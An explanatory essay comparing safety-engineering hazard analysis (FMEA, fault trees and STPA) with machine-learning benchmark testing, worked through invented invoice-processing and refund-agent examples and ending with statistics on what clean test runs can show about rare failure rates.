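# Hazard analysis and machine-learning research: what safety engineering does that benchmark testing does not

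## Hazards, failures and test scores: the basic terms

Hazard analysis is a systematic search for the ways a system could cause harm, carried out by engineers before anyone uses the system. It is routine in aviation, nuclear power, medical devices and weapons, and it produces requirements that the design has to meet. Machine-learning researchers mostly check their work by running a model on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and comparing its score with those of other models. Attempts to bring hazard analysis to machine learning mostly draw on three methods. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list how each part or step can fail and work forward to the effects. With a fault tree, they work back from one unwanted event to its causes. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), they look for problems in how controllers, human or automatic, steer a process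 and receive feedback from it.

Suppose a company uses a language model to read the invoices that suppliers email in and copy each supplier's name and the sum due into a payment program. Before launch, the developers test the model on a thousand invoices, and it copies every one correctly. A supplier then sends an invoice, hears nothing for a month, and sends it again. The model copies both correctly, and the payment program pays every sum it receives, as its programmers intended. A clerk checks only the invoices that the model marks as hard to read, and these two are legible, so the company pays twice. The test could not have caught this because each item was a single invoice, and the double payment resulted from how the model, the payment program and the clerk worked together.

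### Loss, hazard, failure and risk

A loss is an outcome that stakeholders find unacceptable. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) lists injury and death as losses, along with damaged property, a failed mission, a ruined reputation and leaked information. In the invoice case, the loss is money paid out wrongly.

A hazard comes one step before a loss. Leveson and Thomas define it as a system state that will lead to a loss under some worst-case set of environmental conditions. Their example is a nuclear plant that releases radioactive material. Whether anyone dies depends on the wind and the location of the nearest town, which the plant's engineers don't control. They do have some control over the release, so the release is the hazard, even when the wind carries the material out to sea. The definition also has to exclude states the system needs to do its job. "Aircraft in flight"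 can end in a crash, but it isn't a hazard because aircraft have to fly. In the invoice example, the hazard is that the system can send a payment for a debt the company has already settled, and the worst-case condition is that the supplier keeps the money.

Definitions of a hazard differ in which harms they cover. Under MIL-STD-882E, the US military's system-safety standard, a condition counts as a hazard if it could kill or injure people, make workers ill, or damage equipment, property or the environment, according to *System Safety*, an entry in SEBoK, an online reference work on systems engineering. That list omits leaks of personal data, which Leveson and Thomas would include, and the difference matters for software.

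A failure occurs when a component does not do what its specification requires. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Nancy Leveson (2011) gives the example of a driver who brakes too late and hits the car in front. The brakes did not fail, because they worked as specified, but they could not stop the car in time. Reliability is the probability that something meets its specification over a given time and under given conditions. Safety is the absence of accidents, meaning unplanned and unacceptable losses. Leveson argues that engineers habitually treat reliability and safety as one property, although either can exist without the other.

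The loss of the Mars Polar Lander is Leveson's main example of an unsafe system in which nothing failed, since the landing legs and the software both met their specifications. The spacecraft slowed its descent with engines that the software had to shut off when sensors on the legs signalled touchdown. Those sensors also produced spurious signals when the legs unfolded. This was normal and expected, but nobody had included it in the software requirements. Leveson and Thomas suggest it was left out because the software was not supposed to be running at that stage, and the software engineers had started it early to even out the load on the processor. The software registered the spurious signals as a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface.

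"Nothing failed" here means that no part failed. The lander as a whole did not do its job, and someone who counts a gap in the requirements as a failure by the people who wrote them would describe the crash differently. The narrow usage still matters in practice, because an engineer who goes through the parts one at a time and asks how each could break will probably miss this accident.

The opposite case is a system that fails and stays safe. Leveson points to fail-safe design, in which engineers make sure that a breakdown leaves the system in a harmless state. In railway air brakes, for example, air pressure holds the brakes off, so a burst hose stops the train. The brakes are unreliable, but the passengers are unhurt. People can also be unreliable and safe. Leveson notes that operators have often prevented accidents by ignoring a procedure that was wrong for the circumstances, while operators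 at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant contributed to the accident by following their instructions.

Reliability and safety can even conflict. A stronger pressure tank bursts less often but does more damage when it bursts, because it bursts at a higher pressure. Decades earlier, Boeing's *Fault Tree for Safety*, a guide for the company's designers, had made a similar distinction using the example of a leak in an engine's fuel line. A reliability analyst would normally ask whether the engine still runs within tolerance. A safety analyst also has to consider fire, uneven thrust, the accessories the engine drives, the loss of range, and what the aircraft was doing at the time.

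Risk usually means a combination of how bad a harm would be and how likely it is. According to *System Safety*, a page on the US defence procurement website AcqNotes, analysts using MIL-STD-882E give the possible mishap from each hazard a severity category and a probability level. Leveson now rejects this approach, and in her April 2026 article *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* she defines risk by the power of the controls that keep a system within its safety constraints. She argues that probabilities suit parts that wear out at random. Software causes losses without wearing out, by doing exactly what its developers intended in a situation they had misjudged, and there is no failure rate to look up for a mistaken assumption. The objection is a good one, but the power of a control has no obvious unit, so her definition makes it harder to rank two designs. Outside her school, risk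 still means severity combined with probability.

### Where the two practices come from

FMEA is the oldest of the three methods. Perreault, Gallegos and colleagues (2026), in *Usability Challenges of Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA) within the V-Model*, trace it to MIL-P-1629, a procedure that the US military published in 1949. Until then, engineers had concentrated on testing finished designs. The new procedure had them predict failures, rate them and deal with the critical ones before releasing the design. Barsalou (2024), in *75 Years of FMEAs*, found that writers disagree about both the year and the inventor, and that some credit Ford with creating the method in 1977, although Ford and Toyota had used it before then.

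According to Ericson (1999), H. Watson and A. Mearns of Bell Laboratories developed fault trees around 1961 so that the US Air Force could evaluate the launch control system of the Minuteman nuclear missile. Boeing gives the year as 1962. One early Minuteman contract required the use of fault trees to establish the probability of an inadvertent launch, since nobody could wait for such launches to happen and count them. Boeing's engineers later adapted the technique to aircraft, including the company's planned supersonic transport.

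STPA dates from the 2000s. Leveson had begun working on safety after an engineer at Hughes Aircraft telephoned for help with what he called "software safety" on a torpedo project. By about 2000, she writes, she was very discouraged because engineers were diligently carrying out analyses that seemed to have little effect on accidents. She blamed techniques from a simpler, analog world. Teikari (2014), in *Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems*, a review for the Finnish nuclear safety programme, also traces FMEA and fault trees to a time when engineers commonly built systems from mechanical and electrical components.

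Machine learning adopted its own standard method, benchmark testing, after AI research failed to deliver what it had promised. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) recounts that in 1966 the AI researchers Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert asked a group of students to build a significant part of a visual system in one summer. After many promises of this sort failed, the US government cut its funding, and officials at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, needed a way to tell whether the field was making progress. In the late 1980s they introduced the Common Task Framework, in which researchers all worked on the same concrete problem with the same public data, and DARPA tested their programs on data the programs had never processed.

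*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) gives much of the credit for benchmark testing to Fred Jelinek at IBM and Charles Wayne at DARPA, and says it was first used in speech recognition and machine translation. Splitting data into training and test sets was already an old practice. According to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, the new idea was to reuse the same datasets as a common standard, which became easy once a graduate student, David Aha, put a collection of them online for anyone to download.

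The engineers of 1949 wanted another method besides testing because tests of a finished design came too late to change much. DARPA's problem was that researchers made large claims that nobody could check, and a shared test was a sensible remedy. Shared tests have since become the basis of what Freiesleben and Zezulka, borrowing a phrase from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, call the "iron rule" of machine learning, under which a new algorithm gains acceptance largely by beating the best previous score. The rule has been effective in driving research. For example, the protein-structure models recognized with a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry had already succeeded in a benchmark challenge that began in 1994.

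### What each practice produces

A finished FMEA is a table. Perreault and colleagues illustrate one line of it with a circuit board that must send a signal to start monitoring software. The failure mode is that the board sends no signal. The local effect is that the monitoring never starts, the final effect is that the user gets no warning, and the cause is a damaged component on the board. Analysts then rate severity, occurrence and difficulty of detection, usually from 1 to 10, and multiply the three ratings to get a risk priority number, which they use to decide which failures to address first. The line also records a change to the design, new ratings, and evidence that the change worked, such as a test report. A test in an FMEA therefore checks whether a specific safeguard works against a specific failure.

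An STPA links each constraint on the design to a hazard and each hazard to a loss, so a reader can find out why any given requirement exists. For example, Leveson and Thomas link the hazard "aircraft violate minimum separation standards in flight" to the losses it could cause, then reverse it to get a constraint that the design must enforce. The US military's standard also provides for a hazard tracking system, a log that can show each hazard's cause, the safeguards, the check that they work, the name of the person who has to act, and the decision to accept whatever risk remains.

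An entry for the invoice system might run as follows:

- Loss: money paid out wrongly.
- Hazard: the system can send a payment for a debt that the company has already settled.
- Causes: the model receives one invoice at a time, the payment program keeps no list of invoice numbers, and the clerk never sees a legible invoice.
- Requirement: no payment leaves until the program has compared the supplier and invoice number with past payments.
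- Responsible: the programmer who maintains the payment program, for the check; the head of accounts, for deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

The accuracy of the model does not come into it. A better model would pay the supplier twice as well.

Benchmarks yield a number. Freiesleben and Zezulka break a benchmark down into a prediction problem, a standard dataset with separate parts for training and evaluation, a metric, and a public leaderboard. The score is an average. For a model *f* and *n* evaluation items, each with an input *x* and a correct answer *y*, the empirical error is

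(1/*n*) × the sum, over all items, of ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*),

where ℓ is the metric, which measures how far the model's answer lies from the correct one. If ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the result is simply the share of wrong answers. On MNIST, an old benchmark of handwritten digits, current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy, an error of 0.0013. The number also supports an estimate of something nobody has observed, namely the model's average error on new items. For that the evaluation items must be independent of the model, come as independent draws from the same population as the new items, and be numerous enough.

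Anyone with the dataset and the model can repeat a benchmark measurement, and two models with different scores have a clear order. Hazard analysis has little to match this strength, since two teams of analysts may well produce different tables. Perreault and colleagues cite a review by Spreafico, Russo and Rizzi of 220 papers and 109 patents on FMEA, in which poor repeatability and results that depend on the user belong to the most frequent group of complaints. A benchmark score, however, includes none of the information in the invoice entry above, which lists losses, causes and a person's name. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, also lists the standard complaints against benchmarks, including that researchers game them and that results transfer poorly to the real world.

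### Learned systems and general-purpose models

A learned system is a product in which a trained model does part of the work, including the people and software around the model. In the invoice case, the language model is one component of a learned system that also includes the payment program and the clerk. Benchmarks usually score the model component. To find hazards, an analyst has to decide where the system ends, and Leveson and Thomas advise drawing the boundary around the parts that the designers have some control over.

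The operational design domain is the stated set of conditions in which a system is meant to work. The term comes from automated driving, where the makers of a driverless shuttle might limit the vehicle to certain streets, speeds under 40 kilometres an hour, and daylight without snow. Older branches of engineering have the same idea under other names, since reliability holds only "under given conditions". A test result may no longer hold when those conditions change.

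Leveson describes an example of this, a 2014 explosion at a Shell chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Scientists had once shown that the original catalyst in the reactors did not react with ethylbenzene, the liquid that operators used to warm the reactors up. The catalyst's composition changed over the years, but nobody repeated the tests. During a restart, the changed catalyst reacted with the ethylbenzene and produced gas. A protection system then closed the outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, as designed, but this also trapped the gas.

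A general-purpose model is one that its developer releases for many uses without listing them, and large language models are the main example. The same model may process invoices for one customer and answer patients' questions for another. Its developer cannot define the boundary of either system and may not know that they exist. The model has no operational design domain unless somebody writes one. By Leveson's definition, a thing can fail only against requirements that someone has stated or assumed, so without such requirements no behaviour counts as a failure.

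Some institutions already require hazard analysis for AI. According to AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, the US military standard requires the system-safety process to cover hazards from artificial intelligence and autonomy. This rule leaves open how engineers should comply and whether complying would make anyone safer. What does machine-learning practice lack that hazard analysis could supply, and can researchers adopt it?

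The answer to the second half of that question depends partly on how well the methods work in the fields they come from, and there is less evidence on this than their long use would suggest. In 2014 Teikari reported very positive experiences with STPA and wanted more such reports from independent users. Twelve years later Leveson, who invented STPA, wrote that there were still very few scientific comparisons between it and HAZOP, the older method that the chemical industry prefers.

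## How FMEA, fault trees and STPA work

The three methods are easiest to compare on a single system. The example here and its numbers are invented. An online electronics shop has a language-model agent, meaning a language model that can operate other software as well as write text. The agent reads each customer's refund request and the order record, then refuses the request, orders a replacement, or sends a refund command to the payment program. Commands for more than €200 go first to a second language model, the checker, which compares them with the order record and the shop's rules. The checker either passes the command to the payment program or holds it for a human supervisor. The supervisor releases or rejects each held refund on a screen and can also pause the agent.

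### FMEA

*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) describes FMEA in seven steps. Analysts list each part's functions, identify each function's failure modes, rate the effect, cause and means of detection in turn, calculate the risk priority number (RPN), and choose actions.

One of the agent's functions is to judge requests by the shop's rules. It could approve a refund that the shop does not owe, refuse one that the shop does owe, get the amount wrong, or give no answer. Each of these failure modes needs at least one row in the FMEA, and one with several causes needs several. Here are two of the rows, turned on their side to fit the page:

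| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Judge requests by the shop's rules | Judge requests by the shop's rules |
| Failure mode | Agent approves a large refund that the shop does not owe | Agent refuses a small refund that the shop owes |
| Effect | Shop loses about €2,000 | Customer loses about €20 |
| Severity | 8 | 4 |
| Cause | Customer attaches a forged courier's report | Agent miscounts the days since delivery |
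| Occurrence | 3 | 6 |
| Detection | Checker compares the command with the order record | Supervisor reads a weekly sample of refusals |
| Difficulty of detection | 6 | 6 |
| RPN | 8 × 3 × 6 = 144 | 4 × 6 × 6 = 144 |
| Action | Get reports directly from the courier | Have ordinary code count the days |

The third rating must measure how hard a failure is to detect, so that 10 is the worst case. Rismani and colleagues reverse this by describing a scale from least to most likely to be detected. Taken literally, that would give the highest priority to failures that are easy to detect.

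After the shop acts, the analysts rate the row again. If the shop gets its reports directly from the courier, the occurrence rating for forged reports might fall from 3 to 1, which would lower the RPN to 48. The severity rating stays at 8, because a wrong refund would cost as much as before.

Both rows have an RPN of 144, so a loss of €2,000 gets the same priority as a loss of €20. The doubled occurrence rating in the second row offsets the halved severity rating. This offset doesn't make sense because the ratings are ranks, not quantities. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad.

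Suppose an occurrence score of 3 on the shop's scale means one request in 10,000 and a 6 means one in 500. Forged reports then cost an average of 20 cents per request (€2,000 ÷ 10,000), and miscounted days cost 4 cents (€20 ÷ 500). If a 6 meant one request in 50 instead, miscounted days would cost 40 cents and become the bigger problem, but the RPN would still be 144.

Ties like this are common because three ratings from 1 to 10 can combine in 1,000 ways but give only 120 different products. Eighteen combinations have a product of 144, with severities ranging from 2 to 9.

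Analysts can also rate failure modes without multiplication. Thomas (2012), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, reproduces a worksheet from FMECA, a variant of FMEA in which analysts assign each failure mode a level of criticality. A leaking water tank has high criticality because its effect is catastrophic, even though its probability is very low. A valve that sticks open, with a marginal effect and a moderate probability, has low criticality. Analysts still have to decide how much each combination of effect and probability matters, but readers can see that decision in the worksheet.

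The analysts also have to agree on a level of detail. The agent's miscounting is a cause in the table above, but for the engineers who trained the model it would be a failure mode with causes of its own. The NASA guide *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) gives a similar example, a fuel valve that cannot open. This is a cause for the designer of the fuel system, a failure mode for the designer of the valve, and an effect for the designer of the actuator that moves the valve.

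Thomas has two main complaints about FMEA as a safety method. Analysts spend as much effort on harmless failures as on dangerous ones, because they start from the failures and only later learn where each one leads. They also analyze only one failure at a time. For example, the first row above lists the checker only as a means of detection. The checker's own mistakes are in separate rows, and no row combines a mistake by the agent with a mistake by the checker, although the shop usually loses the money only when both occur.

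### Fault trees

According to Stamatelatos and colleagues, a calculation early in the Apollo project gave an unacceptably low chance of getting astronauts to the moon and back. The result discouraged NASA from calculating risks, and the agency relied on FMEA and other methods without probabilities until after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. It then began to use fault trees more.

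An analyst begins a fault tree with the top event, the unwanted event that the tree explains. The wording has to be precise enough for anyone to tell whether the event has happened, and Stamatelatos and colleagues write that analysts get it wrong surprisingly often. Their example is a cooling system that needs two of its three pumps to run for 12 hours. The top event is that two pumps fail to start or to keep running for the 12 hours, because "cooling fails" would be too vague. For the shop, the top event could be "the shop pays a refund of more than €200 that it does not owe".

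From there the analyst works back in small steps, looking only for the immediate causes of each event. If no water comes out of a tap, either the tap is blocked or no water is reaching it. The analyst follows the second possibility back to the next valve rather than jumping to a burst pipe in the street. In the shop, the payment program pays a large refund because it receives a command, and that command comes from either the checker or the supervisor. The analyst stops at basic events, which the tree does not break down further.

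Gates connect the events. Below an OR gate, any one event is enough to cause the event above it. Below an AND gate, all of them have to happen. A small tree for the shop looks like this:

- Top event: the shop pays a refund of more than €200 that it does not owe (OR)
  - The checker passes on a wrong approval (AND)
    - A: the agent approves a refund that the shop does not owe
    - B: the checker fails to notice
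  - C: the supervisor releases a held refund that the shop does not owe

A minimal cut set is a set of basic events that is enough to cause the top event, but would not be enough if any one of them were removed. The shop's tree has two, {A, B} and {C}. The second contains only one event, so a single mistake by the supervisor can cause the loss.

Thomas reproduces a slightly larger tree from the original Bell Laboratories study. In it, a hot-water tank bursts if the relief valve fails and either the temperature device, the controller or the gas valve fails to shut off the gas. The tree has three minimal cut sets, each pairing the relief valve with one of the other parts. Because the relief valve appears in all three, it may deserve attention first.

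If the analyst knows the probabilities of the basic events, the gates give the probability of the top event. Jimenez-Roa, Heskes and Stoelinga (2021), in *Fault Trees, Decision Trees, And Binary Decision Diagrams*, work through an example with the standard formulas, which hold for independent events:

- AND gate: P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)
- OR gate: P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B)

The subtraction in the OR formula avoids counting twice the cases in which both events happen.

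Suppose that the agent wrongly approves 1% of large requests and the checker independently misses 5% of those. The AND gate multiplies these probabilities to give 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, or 5 wrong payments in 10,000 large requests. Suppose also that the supervisor wrongly releases a held refund in 1 of every 10,000 large requests. A refund that the checker has passed never reaches the supervisor, so the two paths cannot overlap and the OR gate adds their probabilities to give 0.0005 + 0.0001 = 0.0006, or 6 in 10,000.

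The agent and the checker may not fail independently. If the shop measured the 5% on requests its own staff made up, the checker may do worse on requests that have already fooled the agent, for example because the same forged report fools both models.

With these figures, the shop can compare possible changes. If the supervisor never made a mistake, wrong payments would fall only from 6 to 5 in 10,000. If the checker missed half as many wrong approvals, wrong payments would fall to 3.5 in 10,000. If the checker passed everything, wrong payments would rise to 100 in 10,000, and the supervisor would have nothing left to release.

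The shop could also use three checkers and pay only if at least two of them pass the refund. Jimenez-Roa and colleagues include a gate for this, which requires at least *k* of *N* events. If each checker misses a wrong approval with probability *p*, at least two of the three miss it with probability

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³.

For *p* = 0.05 this is 0.00725, so the checkers together miss about 0.7% of wrong approvals instead of 5%. The formula again holds only if the checkers fail independently, which three copies of one model would hardly do.

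Real fault trees can have more than a million minimal cut sets. Software usually multiplies the probabilities within each set and adds the results, ignoring the overlaps and the least probable sets. Stamatelatos and colleagues consider this accurate enough when most basic events have probabilities below 0.1.

The probabilities are harder to get. For a machine part, analysts usually start from a failure rate λ, in failures per hour, and calculate the probability of a failure within *t* hours as 1 − e^(−λ*t*), which is close to λ*t* when λ*t* is small. For example, NASA put the rate of external leaks from a burst disk, a safety membrane in the space shuttle's auxiliary power units, at 0.0000255 per hour, so the probability of a leak within 217.5 hours is about 0.0055. The best source for such a rate is the same part's record on earlier missions, and the worst is a general handbook.

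The refund agent does not wear out, so a rate per hour would mean little. Its 1% is a probability per request, the same kind of number Stamatelatos and colleagues use for human errors. The shop would have to get this probability from a test, so a benchmark score could serve as the probability of one basic event in a hazard analysis, provided the test requests resemble the real ones.

A fault tree includes only the causes that somebody thought of. Stamatelatos and colleagues warn that it doesn't model everything that can go wrong, since the analyst chooses the top event and decides which causes are realistic. Thomas found gaps in the tree for a real system that helps aircraft avoid collisions. The tree lists several reasons why an air traffic controller might not notice that two flight paths conflict, but it omits the possibility that the controller misses a warning on the screen. It also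 has a box for the failure of the computer systems with nothing below it. The method has no rule for when to stop looking for further causes, and Thomas writes that analysts often stop when the causes are no longer obvious, so they may miss important ones.

Thomas, who later wrote the *STPA Handbook* with Leveson, classes fault trees among the "failure-based" methods, which he says leave out accidents that happen without a failure. But in the NASA guide, Stamatelatos and colleagues define faults more broadly than failures, to include a part that works properly at the wrong time. In their example, a drawbridge opens without warning because its attendant gave the command at the wrong time. The bridge did not fail, since it is supposed to open on command, but the event still belongs in the tree.

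So a fault tree can include an accident in which every part works, but nothing in the procedure helps an analyst think of one. For example, Event C in the shop's tree is the supervisor releasing a refund that the shop does not owe. The analyst has given this event a probability, but the tree does not show why a careful supervisor would do it.

### STPA

An analyst using STPA also starts from what must not happen, but then studies commands and information instead of a chain of events. The first of the four steps is to name the losses and hazards. The shop might list two of each, with the resulting loss in brackets after each hazard:

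- L-1: The shop loses money.
- L-2: A customer goes without money that the shop owes.
- H-1: The refund system gives back more on an order, in money or goods, than the shop owes. [L-1]
- H-2: The refund system leaves a refund unpaid after the legal deadline. [L-2]

Leveson and Thomas recommend listing no more than about seven to ten hazards and not mentioning individual parts of the system in them. "The agent miscounts the days" would not qualify as a hazard, because it describes one cause and could lead the analyst to overlook other ways of reaching the same state. They also rule out the word "unsafe", because "the system makes unsafe payments" doesn't specify which payments the designers have to prevent.

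Inverting H-1 gives the safety constraint that the refund system must not refund more on an order than the shop owes. A constraint can also cover what happens if prevention fails. For example, if the system overpays, the shop must find out in time to stop the bank transfer.

In the second step, the analyst draws a control structure, a diagram of who can give commands to whom and what information comes back. Those with more authority are higher up, so commands run downwards and feedback runs upwards. In words, the shop's control structure is as follows:

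- The supervisor can pause the agent and can release or reject a held refund. The supervisor's feedback is a screen that lists the held refunds and refreshes once an hour.
- The agent can order a replacement or send a refund command. It receives the customers' messages and the order record.
- The checker can pass or hold a large refund. It receives the agent's command and the order record.
- The payment program and the warehouse are at the bottom. They carry out the commands and enter each payment and shipment in the order record.

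A line in the diagram means that someone can send a command, but the recipient may not obey it. Leveson and Thomas write that drawing the diagram is sometimes enough to expose a flaw, such as two controllers that can give conflicting commands without either detecting the conflict. The shop has this flaw because the supervisor can refund an order while the agent is replacing the product.

The third step is to go through the commands and look for unsafe control actions. There are four types, and for the supervisor's command to release a held refund they might be:

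1. Not giving the command: the supervisor does not release a refund that the shop owes, and the legal deadline passes. [H-2]
2. Giving the command: the supervisor releases a refund for an order that the shop has already settled with a replacement. [H-1]
3. Giving it too early, too late or in the wrong order: the supervisor releases a refund before the customer has sent back a product that the rules require the shop to receive first. [H-1]
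4. Stopping too soon or continuing too long: this does not apply, because releasing a refund takes one click. It would apply to a pause, which the supervisor could lift before anyone had corrected the agent's instructions.

Each entry states the controller, the type, the command, the context and the hazard. The context is essential because releasing a refund is dangerous only in some circumstances. It has to describe the actual situation, not what the controller believes. "When the supervisor thinks the order is still open" would be a possible cause of the second entry, and causes are identified in the fourth step.

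Thomas gives this step a mathematical form. He writes a hazardous control action as (*S*, *T*, *CA*, *C*), where *S* is the controller, *T* is either "provided" or "not provided", *CA* is the control action, and *C* is the context, a combination of values of several variables. For the release command, three yes-or-no variables might be whether the product has come back, whether the shop has sent a replacement, and whether the deadline has arrived. They give 2³ = 8 contexts, and the two values of *T* make 16 combinations. Each further yes-or-no variable doubles that number. The mathematical form lets a program list all the combinations, and the analysts then strike out the harmless ones and consider timing separately.

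The same notation can reveal contradictions. If giving a command and withholding it would each create a hazard in the same context, the controller is required both to give the command and not to give it, so the design or its requirements must change.

Thomas gives the example of an automatic door controller on a moving train with a fire on board. Opening the doors could injure the passengers, and keeping the doors closed could trap them, so the designers might provide a way into the next carriage. The shop faces a similar conflict if a returned product is lost in the post and the refund deadline arrives. The supervisor can't make the right decision about the refund until the shop has decided who pays for lost parcels.

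### From a loss scenario to a test

The fourth step is to write loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe control action could arise or how the system could carry out a safe command wrongly. Many involve a mistaken process model. A process model is the information a controller acts on, such as stored values in a program or a person's understanding of the situation.

The explosion at Shell's Moerdijk plant had a cause of this kind, in addition to the changed catalyst. Leveson reports that the operators increased the heat when it was already too high. They thought the reactor was starting up too slowly, regarded the alarms as normal during a start-up, and had no information about how fast the temperature was rising. Leveson and Thomas describe a similar problem in software. While an aircraft's anti-skid system is working, the measured wheel speed can briefly drop to zero, and the automatic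 brake controller may then treat the moving aircraft as stopped and fail to brake.

For the second unsafe control action in the shop example, the analyst might write this scenario. A customer asks for €900 back for a laptop that arrived broken. The agent correctly approves the refund, but the checker holds it because the shop's rules require a person to look at photographs of damage. The refund appears on the supervisor's screen at 10:00. At 10:20 the customer writes that they would accept a new laptop instead, and the agent orders one, as the rules allow when the shop has not yet paid a refund. At 10:40 the supervisor looks at the photographs, finds the claim valid and releases the refund, so the customer gets both €900 and a new laptop.

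No part failed. Both models followed the rules, the screen refreshed on schedule, the supervisor judged the photographs correctly, and the payment program carried out its instructions. The scenario also explains event C in the fault tree. The supervisor was careful, but the information on the screen was 40 minutes old.

In other scenarios the command is right but the system carries it out wrongly. Leveson and Thomas describe a navy pilot who, in a planned test, aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile. The software was designed to switch missiles if the selected one was in a poor position. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software fired a live missile instead. In the shop, the supervisor might reject a refund that the payment program had already sent to the bank.

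To cover security, the analyst also considers how an adversary could cause each scenario. For example, a customer who has discovered the hourly refresh could deliberately ask for the replacement.

Reversing the second unsafe control action gives another constraint, that the supervisor must not release a refund for an order the shop has already settled. Telling the supervisor this would be useless, because the screen shows the order as open. A better requirement, drawn from the scenario, is that the payment program must read the current order record at the moment of release and block the payment if the shop has already ordered a replacement. The agent needs a matching rule against ordering a replacement while a refund is on hold. Without it, the supervisor could release the refund and the agent could send the laptop a second later.

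The scenario can also be used as a test. A tester orders a laptop, asks for a refund, waits for the request to appear on the supervisor's screen, asks for a replacement instead, and presses the release button before the screen refreshes. The tester then repeats this with the two commands in the opposite order, and again with both at almost the same time. The system passes if the customer never gets both the refund and the replacement. A benchmark of refund decisions would probably miss the problem, because every decision in the scenario was correct given the information available.

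Leveson and Thomas state that the four types of unsafe control action are provably complete. The types cover the ways a command can be wrong, but an analyst can still miss a context or cause. For example, an analyst will think of the laptop scenario only if they remember that customers can change their minds. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a more formal procedure for the fourth step, partly to help new practitioners who get stuck and partly to make gaps easier to find. These aims suggest that the step has relied heavily on the analyst's skill.

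STPA's developers report that it finds more than the older methods, but it leaves some things out by design. It is a worst-case method, so analysts keep an unsafe control action on the list even if a safeguard exists, and they do not estimate how likely the action is. They can rank results by how serious the losses are, but this does not separate a daily problem from one that might occur once in a century. Leveson and Thomas note that a control structure usually leaves out physical distances, which matter when fire can spread from one part to another.

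In *An STPA Primer* (2013), Leveson argues that every hazard analysis depends on an assumption about how accidents happen, even if the analyst is unaware of making one. The assumptions behind the three methods go a long way towards explaining what each can find:

| Method | Assumes | Finds | Misses | Example from the shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMEA | Harm begins when a part or step fails | The effects of each failure and weak points in detection | Combinations of failures, and accidents in which every part works | A forged report misleads the agent |
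| Fault tree | Analysts can trace an unwanted event back to basic events, which are independent in the usual calculations | Combinations of events that are enough to cause the top event, and its probability | Other unwanted events, and causes that did not occur to the analyst | The agent approves a wrong refund and the checker misses it, in 5 of 10,000 large requests |
| STPA | Harm comes from inadequate control, including control based on wrong information | Conflicting commands, late or missing feedback, and gaps in requirements | Probabilities, many effects of physical distance, and contexts that did not occur to the analyst | The customer gets both a refund and a replacement |

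## What benchmark results can and cannot show about safety

The fault tree for the electronics shop used error rates of 1% for the agent and 5% for the checker. A few hundred trials are enough for at least a rough estimate of rates this high. Many safety requirements concern much rarer events, and a system can get through a long test without failing and still fail thousands of times in use.

### How many clean trials it takes

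Suppose a system fails on each trial with probability *p*, and the trials are independent. The probability that *n* trials in a row go well is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean run, statisticians usually set this probability to 5% and solve for *p*. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, the result is

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

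If a system has no failures in n independent tests, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this formula in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who have not yet had a disastrous complication with an operation. It works well when n is more than about 30.

A perfect score on 1,000 items is consistent with a failure rate of 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. The true rate may be far lower, but the test doesn't show that. To show that a system fails less than once in a million uses, testers need about three million clean trials drawn from real use. If one of the trials fails, they need about 4.7 million in total.

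Aerospace engineers ran into this limit with ordinary software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run for about 10 billion hours between failures, so testers with one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see it fail. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait 114 years.

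Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined two shortcuts. In the first, programmers fix each bug as they find it and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. In one program from an earlier experiment, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

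The second shortcut is to have separate teams write versions of a program and let the versions vote. This makes failure extremely unlikely if the versions fail independently, an assumption the shop would also have to make about its three checkers. John Knight and Leveson tested the assumption with 27 versions of a program and a million inputs, and the versions failed together much more often than independent ones would have. Butler and Finelli conclude that an experiment can show that such an assumption is wrong, but no feasible experiment can show that it holds for extremely reliable software.

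Language models are easier to test than flight software in one respect, because a company can run many copies at once and doesn't have to wait for real events. Testing three million short prompts is therefore expensive but possible. By Butler and Finelli's figures, a test to their one-in-a-billion standard takes about 1.3 years instead of a million if the system receives one input a day in use and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second.

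Someone has to decide whether each answer in a test was right, and this often takes longer than producing the answer. If a second language model judges the answers and wrongly marks one good answer in 1,000 as a failure, three million trials will produce about 3,000 false alarms. People then have to check those, and they still don't know how many real failures the model missed.

The trials also have to be independent, and benchmark prompts often aren't, because their writers produce many variants from a few templates. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies a standard correction from survey statistics. If prompts come in groups of *m*, and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, then *n* prompts carry roughly as much information as

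*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, so a clean run gives an upper bound of about 0.6%. If the prompts came in groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.1, they would be worth only about 153 independent prompts, and the bound would rise to about 2%.

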